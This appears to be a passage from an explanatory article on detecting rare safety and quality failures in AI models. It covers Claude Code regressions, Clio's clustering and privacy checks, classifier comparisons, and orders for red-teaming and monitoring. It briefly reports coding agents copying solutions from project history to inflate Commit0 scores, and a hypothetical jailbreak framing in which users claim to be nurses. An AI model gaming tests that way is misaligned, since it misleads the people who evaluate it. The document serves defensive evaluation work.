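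Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't freely collect bad answers and check what they had in common. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

From March 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, each of which affected a different part of its traffic:

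| Change | Dates | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had tested the first change, and averaging did not hide its effect. The evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the company considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and most of them never changed the default themselves.

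The second was a failure that the tests didn't cover. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, but the program deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a new session for each task can't trigger this fault. Anthropic's staff also missed it, partly because an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions.

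Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality from the third change, an instruction in the system prompt. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. The original tests had therefore left out tasks on which the instruction lowered quality.

None of the three changes affected Anthropic's developer interface, so tests of the model alone would have missed all of them. This is another reason to test the model and the product separately.

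### How Clio groups conversations

Complaints reveal only what users notice and report. Clio, a tool that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns in ordinary conversations instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Other features, such as the number of turns, need only a simple count.
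2. An algorithm called k-means groups conversations whose answers have similar embeddings. It puts every conversation in exactly one cluster.
3. Claude names and describes each cluster. It sees 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 most similar ones from outside it, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart.
4. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

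To remove private details, Clio has Claude leave them out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and a model deletes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

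Because Clio samples harmless conversations as well as harmful ones, it can help estimate what share of conversations contain failures, which a collection of red-team failures alone cannot do. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs only about $49.

### Comparing a classifier with a second opinion

Anthropic also runs safety classifiers that flag conversations for possible violations of its rules. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

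| | Classifiers flag few | Classifiers flag many |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern score** | Possible missed harm, such as translations of sexually explicit text | Agreement, such as "ethically unconstrained" roleplay |
| **Low concern score** | Agreement, such as legal discussions | Possible false alarms, such as advice on CVs |

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so each explains about half of the variance in the other. The disagreements were useful because they showed gaps in the classifiers, which often failed to flag sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

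The classifiers wrongly flagged CVs because they contain personal information, which also appears in attempts to track people. They also flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and some programming questions that involved network security. Anthropic could have learned from an overall false-alarm rate that the classifiers made such mistakes, but not that job seekers and Dungeons & Dragons players were among those affected.

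Claude may have refused even when a flag was missed, so the comparison measures weaknesses in the classifiers, not the rate of harm. It also can't reveal a cluster of harm that both systems miss, because their results would agree.

Averages can hide failures inside a cluster too. If ten conversations in a cluster of 1,000 have a concern score of 5 and the rest have a 1, the average is 1.04. Analysts looking for clusters with high scores would miss this one.

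### How accurate Clio is

| What Tamkin and colleagues checked | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Concern scores | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores |
| Assignment to clusters | 5,904 assignments | About 3% of each cluster didn't clearly belong |
| Recovery of known topics, ordinary data | 19,476 artificial conversations | 94% accurate |
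| Recovery of known topics, concerning data | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% accurate |

Accuracy on the ordinary artificial data was similar in all 15 languages tested, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. In the concerning data, some categories overlapped, and Claude was sometimes evasive when writing and sorting the test conversations. The lower accuracy on concerning data is more relevant to safety.

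These checks provide little evidence about whether Clio can find rare failures. The ordinary test had 20 topics with an average of about 970 conversations each, so it didn't test whether Clio can find a topic that appears once in 10,000 conversations. The correlation of 0.84 may also be higher than it would be in normal use. Safety tools had flagged half of the 200 conversations, and a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations is easier to rank than a sample in which nearly all are harmless.

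Tamkin and colleagues treat the clusters as leads to investigate, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's results. In one case, Clio grouped requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam.

### Current use and similar systems

Anthropic still uses the tool, which is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 notice on *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced it. In a pilot that began in February 2026, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, but received only cluster descriptions and counts.

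According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the instructions for naming clusters favour descriptions of harm, so an ordinary correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence". If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, however small, so Anthropic recommends always offering a "nothing notable" option.

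According to the appendix, clusters also can't show how common a harm is, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Researchers who want a rate should define categories in advance and have a classifier count the cases in each. The published accuracy figures apply only to topics. A search for failing answers would depend most on Claude's judgements of how a model behaved, and the original study didn't validate those.

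Other researchers have tried to give such systems a formal privacy guarantee. *Clio* relies on several safeguards without a mathematical proof, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that an attacker who plants conversations can get around them. *Urania* (2025) produces similar summaries under differential privacy, which limits how much any one contribution can change the probability of any output. For a mechanism M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution, the basic form of the guarantee is

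P(M(D) gives a certain output) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) gives that output)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a system that adds random noise to each cluster's size and uses the noisy size to decide which clusters to keep. According to the paper, a user with many conversations can influence several clusters at once, which makes the privacy guarantee harder to achieve for users than for single conversations.

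Such noise matters most for small clusters. With a common type of noise and ε = 0.1, the count for each cluster has a standard deviation of about 14. This makes almost no difference to a cluster of 10,000 conversations, but a cluster of 20 could easily appear to have 5 or 35.

### Privacy thresholds and rare groups

Clio drops clusters below a minimum size to protect people whose conversations are unusual, but this can also remove the group an evaluator is looking for. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example. Suppose speakers of one language write one in every 10,000 conversations, and Claude fails 80% of their requests. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of theirs, including about 20 failures. Even if Clio put all 25 in one cluster, a minimum of 50 would remove it.

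Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, which brings back the averaging problem. If the 25 conversations join 475 others with a failure rate of 2%, the merged cluster has a failure rate of

(25 × 80% + 475 × 2%) / 500 = 5.9%

A larger sample helps, because the minimum is a fixed number. One million conversations would include about 100 from this group. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The testers couldn't identify any users.

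Aggregating conversations mainly hinders searches for rare groups and does little harm to studies of common uses. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compared results from single conversations with those from large clusters and found similar shares of use across occupations.

For its own safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This removes the conflict for some kinds of misuse but reduces those users' privacy. It doesn't help outside researchers, who receive only the filtered results.

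Small groups can disappear even without a minimum size, because the k-means algorithm may put a rare kind of request in a larger cluster on a similar subject. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The pilot studies excluded traffic from business customers and developers who use Claude through its programming interface, so the results didn't reflect failures specific to their products. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location. An evaluator could use it to compare Spanish with English conversations, but not users in Mexico with users in Spain.

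### Complaints and unknown rates of harm

Complaints can reveal failures that these tools miss, but some users complain far more than others. Fortune (2026) reports that the backlash over Claude Code came from some of its power users, including an AI executive at AMD. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Few people outside software have such records or could analyse them. In the same article, a user points out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

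Suppose an AI system fails for 2% of the 10,000 people who use it in one language, and a tenth of those affected complain. The developer receives 20 complaints. In a second language, the system fails for 80% of its 100 users, but only one in 20 of those affected complains, perhaps because the feedback form is in English. The developer receives four complaints from this group, although its failure rate is 40 times as high.

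Harmful answers can be even less visible, because the person who receives one may have wanted it. A user who gets instructions for fraud has no reason to report them, and a user with delusions may give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms them. Anthropic's privacy rules also make these answers harder to find, since engineers have the least access to conversations that nobody has reported.

Classifier flags don't give the true rate of harm either. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags

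0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 1% ≈ 1.09%

of all conversations, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful. To correct the figure, the developer needs to know both error rates in real traffic, and these may differ between languages and topics.

To estimate how much harm a classifier misses, people have to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three the harmful rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations in every million. Setting a separate limit for each language would require reading another 3,000 private conversations per language, nearly all of them harmless.

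## The methods compared on one test set

In case B, the invented test with 2,000 prompts in 40 languages, one weak language accounts for 40 of the 80 failures. Suppose 20 more come from prompts in which the writer claims to be a nurse, a framing nobody has labelled. These 20 prompts cover different topics, each in a different language, and the model fails all of them. The last 20 failures come from 200 borderline requests for copyrighted text, which the model fails one time in ten. It passes the other 1,730 prompts.

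These numbers are also invented, for a case where runs are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. The counts in the last three columns are averages.

| Group | Prompts | Failure rate per run | Failures in one run | Prompts failing at least once in ten runs | Prompts failing at least five times in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language | 50 | 80% | 40 | 50 | 49.7 |
| Nurse framing | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
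| Copyright | 200 | 10% | 20 | 130 | 0.3 |
| All others | 1,730 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 200 | 70 |

### Breakdown by language

A breakdown by language needs no new answers. It reveals the weak language, which has about 40 failures in 50 prompts, while the other 39 languages have about one each. It misses the nurse framing because a nurse prompt raises a language's expected failure rate from 1% to 3%, and that difference of one failure in 50 prompts is too small to notice.

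Even the failures in the weak language are detected only if the judge understands that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that judge models are inconsistent across languages and often overrate answers in low-resource ones. If the judge missed half of the failures in the weak language, the measured failure rate for that language would be 40% instead of 80%, and the tested model's overall score would rise from 96% to 97%.

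### Repeated runs

Running each prompt ten times produces 20,000 answers. About 70 prompts fail at least five times, nearly all from the weak language and the nurse group. Requiring five failures also filters out random judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would add about 19 failures to a single run but almost no prompts to the list of 70. The list alone doesn't show what the prompts have in common, but sorting it by language separates the 50 in the weak language from the other 20, which are each in a different language.

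An evaluator can get nearly the same list with far fewer answers by running all 2,000 prompts once and then running only the 80 failures nine more times, which takes 2,720 answers in total. About 60 prompts then fail at least five times. These are 40 prompts in the weak language and all 20 nurse prompts. This method misses ten weak-language prompts that happened to pass the first time, but the other 40 are more than enough to reveal the weakness in that language.

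This shortcut works only for frequent failures. To find rare ones, an evaluator has to repeat prompts that passed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test. The overall failure rate hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five of the first runs, 790 failed at least once in the longer test.

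They also tried to predict which of the 4,923 prompts would fail, using only their text and the first five runs. The 10% of prompts that their prediction model ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random choice. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed found 24%. For Gemma 3n E4B, the prediction model found 19% and the similarity ranking found 17%.

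Some of these hidden failures may be judge errors, which add up over 150 runs. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of 200 sampled answers.

Recommendations on the number of runs seem to conflict because they serve different goals. Larsen advises one run at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures to find the majority verdict, which a single run at temperature 0 nearly always matches. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and only 20 at 0.8 to catch occasional failures, which take more runs to appear at low temperatures because the answers vary less.

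### Slice discovery

Algorithms such as Domino can find the nurse group only if the embeddings place its prompts close together. Embeddings that mostly reflect topic would scatter the 20 prompts among fraud, weapons and other subjects. The group an algorithm finds doesn't need to match the nurse group exactly, though. If it contained the 20 nurse prompts and 60 ordinary ones, its failure rate would still be about 26%.

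In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted weak groups in image classifiers to measure how much the property defining a group affects whether algorithms find it. All four algorithms they tested were less likely to find groups defined by an object's position in the picture. The defining property mattered less for algorithms that used the tested model's own internal representation than for those that used another model's.

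The algorithms also did worse when a classifier had several weak groups, partly because they merged those groups. On artificial images, Domino found 64% of the planted groups and PlaneSpot found 88%. On real photographs, the figures were 38% and 48%, even with a looser standard for success. The example has two groups with high failure rates, so an evaluator should set the weak language aside before searching for other weak groups.

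The nurse prompts are harder to group because they are in 20 languages and share few words. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a study of AI agents that write software, offers one possible remedy. Embeddings of an agent's raw actions tended to group them by project instead of by what the agent was trying to do, so the researchers had a language model summarise each action without the project's details before computing the embedding. In one test, a reviewer who followed the study's ranking of actions reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after about three actions with these summaries, compared with 31 without them.

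For safety prompts, a model could similarly summarise how each request is framed and leave out its topic and language. This could group the nurse prompts together, but the evaluator has to guess that framing matters. A summary that left out the writer's claimed profession would hide the group completely.

### Clustering the failures

Clustering the 80 failures from one run gives, at best, a group of 40 and two groups of about 20, one for nurse prompts and one for copyright prompts. The two smaller groups look equally important, and the copyright group is the larger of them in more than four runs out of ten. Counting the successes as well shows the difference, since the model failed all 20 nurse prompts but only 20 of the 200 copyright prompts.

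Real clusters would be less tidy. The error descriptions that Huang and colleagues use to group failures may help less with safety failures, because "gave harmful instructions" describes most of them. If their algorithm left as many failures ungrouped here as in their own tests, only 10 to 14 of the nurse failures would be in a cluster. Labels for the cause of each failure don't solve this, because they can change with the wording of the labelling instructions.

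### Side-by-side comparison

The table also includes item response models, which could show whether the nurse prompts are hard for every model or only for this one, assuming results from 39 other models are available.

| Method | Data needed | Extra cost in the example | What it finds | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by language | Language labels | None | The weak language | The nurse framing | Mistranslated prompts, or a judge that misreads the language |
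| Repeated runs | Access to the same model and settings | 18,000 answers, or 720 when repeating only failures | 60 to 70 prompts that usually fail | What the prompts share | Prompts that the judge misreads every time |
| Item response model | Many models' results on the same items | 78,000 answers | Prompts that this model fails but similar models pass | Prompts that every model fails | Extreme estimates based on a few failures |
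| Slice discovery | Embeddings and verdicts for all 2,000 prompts | Some computing, and time to read the groups | Either group, if the embeddings capture its shared property | Groups that the embeddings scatter | A group made up of the errors on an ordinary topic |
| Clustering of failures | The 80 failures | Some computing, and time to read the clusters | Recurring topics or errors | How often similar prompts succeed | A large cluster with a low failure rate, such as copyright |

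If the test contained no nurse prompts, all five methods would miss the framing.

### A possible order for red-teaming

The example and the studies suggest an order for red-teaming: repeat, group, describe, confirm. This order is inferred from studies of the separate steps and has not been tested as a full protocol.

The evaluator should repeat the failed prompts first, because rerunning only the failures takes little compute and removes nearly all the copyright prompts before anyone looks for patterns. Without this step, a quarter of the failures the evaluator groups would be borderline requests. The evaluator should keep the removed prompts on a separate list, because someone who tries a copyright request ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

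The evaluator then groups the 60 remaining prompts, first by their recorded labels. Setting aside those in the weak language leaves 20, few enough to read in translation. If hundreds remained, slice discovery on the full test would be more practical.

At least two people should then independently describe what the prompts in each group share, and check the passed prompts for the same property.

To check the description, the evaluator writes 20 new harmful requests in languages other than the weak one, each with and without the claim to be a nurse. If the claim made no difference and these requests failed at the overall rate of 4%, the chance of four or more failures among the 20 nurse versions would be below 1%. If all 20 nurse versions fail, the 95% lower bound on their true failure rate is 86%. Comparing them with the versions without the claim shows whether the claim matters or the new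 requests are just harder.

Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for cases that contradict a description. Here, the evaluator could try the same requests from people who claim to be doctors or teachers. If the model fails on these too, the description "nurse" is too narrow.

Search algorithms can also return descriptions that are too narrow. In the controlled test by Repantis and colleagues, long-chain questions had an overall error rate of 65%. SliceLine added further conditions, such as where the needed rows were in the tables, and reported groups of these questions with error rates of 88% and 95%. Repantis and colleagues caution that splitting the same results in new ways isn't independent confirmation, so the evaluator needs new prompts to learn whether the extra conditions matter.

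### A different order for monitoring

After release, a developer has a huge number of conversations, but few have been judged, and most prompts appear only once. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching identified 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, and looser matching identified 31.32%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also found many repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. But these repeats are probably mostly popular questions, so they reveal little about rare groups.

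Reviewers should group conversations before sampling them. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a harmful request from someone who claims to be a nurse. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. If a tool such as Clio puts the 100 in one cluster, the reviewer can instead read 20 conversations from each of the 50 most suspicious clusters, which is also 1,000 in total. This works only if the nurse cluster ranks among those 50. Clio (Tamkin et al.) lets analysts view clusters by size, growth rate and safety-classifier scores, which are reasonable starting points for a ranking.

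Another way to rank groups is to compare one set of conversations with another, such as those from a new model and its predecessor. Hodoscope does this for agents' actions. It places similar actions near each other on a map and highlights areas where one group of agents is more active than the others:

difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

A person then reads actions from the highlighted areas. Zhong and colleagues used the tool and found that some agents were copying solutions from the project history in Commit0, a programming test. After the test's maintainers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

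Across three tests, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's ranking reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. A judge model might not have helped. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test, it described the action as routine until they told it about the exploit. But comparison misses failures that are equally common in every group. If the old model failed the nurse prompts as often as the new one, comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

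Once a developer has groups to check, it has to decide which conversations people should label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the data into strata and, within each one, samples more heavily where a score suggests an error. It gives those items less weight in the average. On a test of handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.99%, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, 50 were worth about 80 random ones.

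These were image and table classifiers, not chatbots, and the method estimates the overall error rate instead of finding groups. A developer could use a harm classifier's score in the same way, but the method would save little effort on failures that the classifier scores as unlikely to be harmful. The developer should therefore also label some conversations chosen completely at random.

In monitoring, repeated runs come last, after reviewers have described a suspicious group. Reviewers can then write new prompts that fit the description and run each one several times. Using new prompts avoids replaying users' private conversations. If the failure is real, the developer can add its description to the judge's instructions and count new cases in later traffic. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, adding such descriptions raised weaker judges' AUC by up to 6.5 percentage points. The developer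 can also add the new prompts, labeled by framing, to the test set for the next release.
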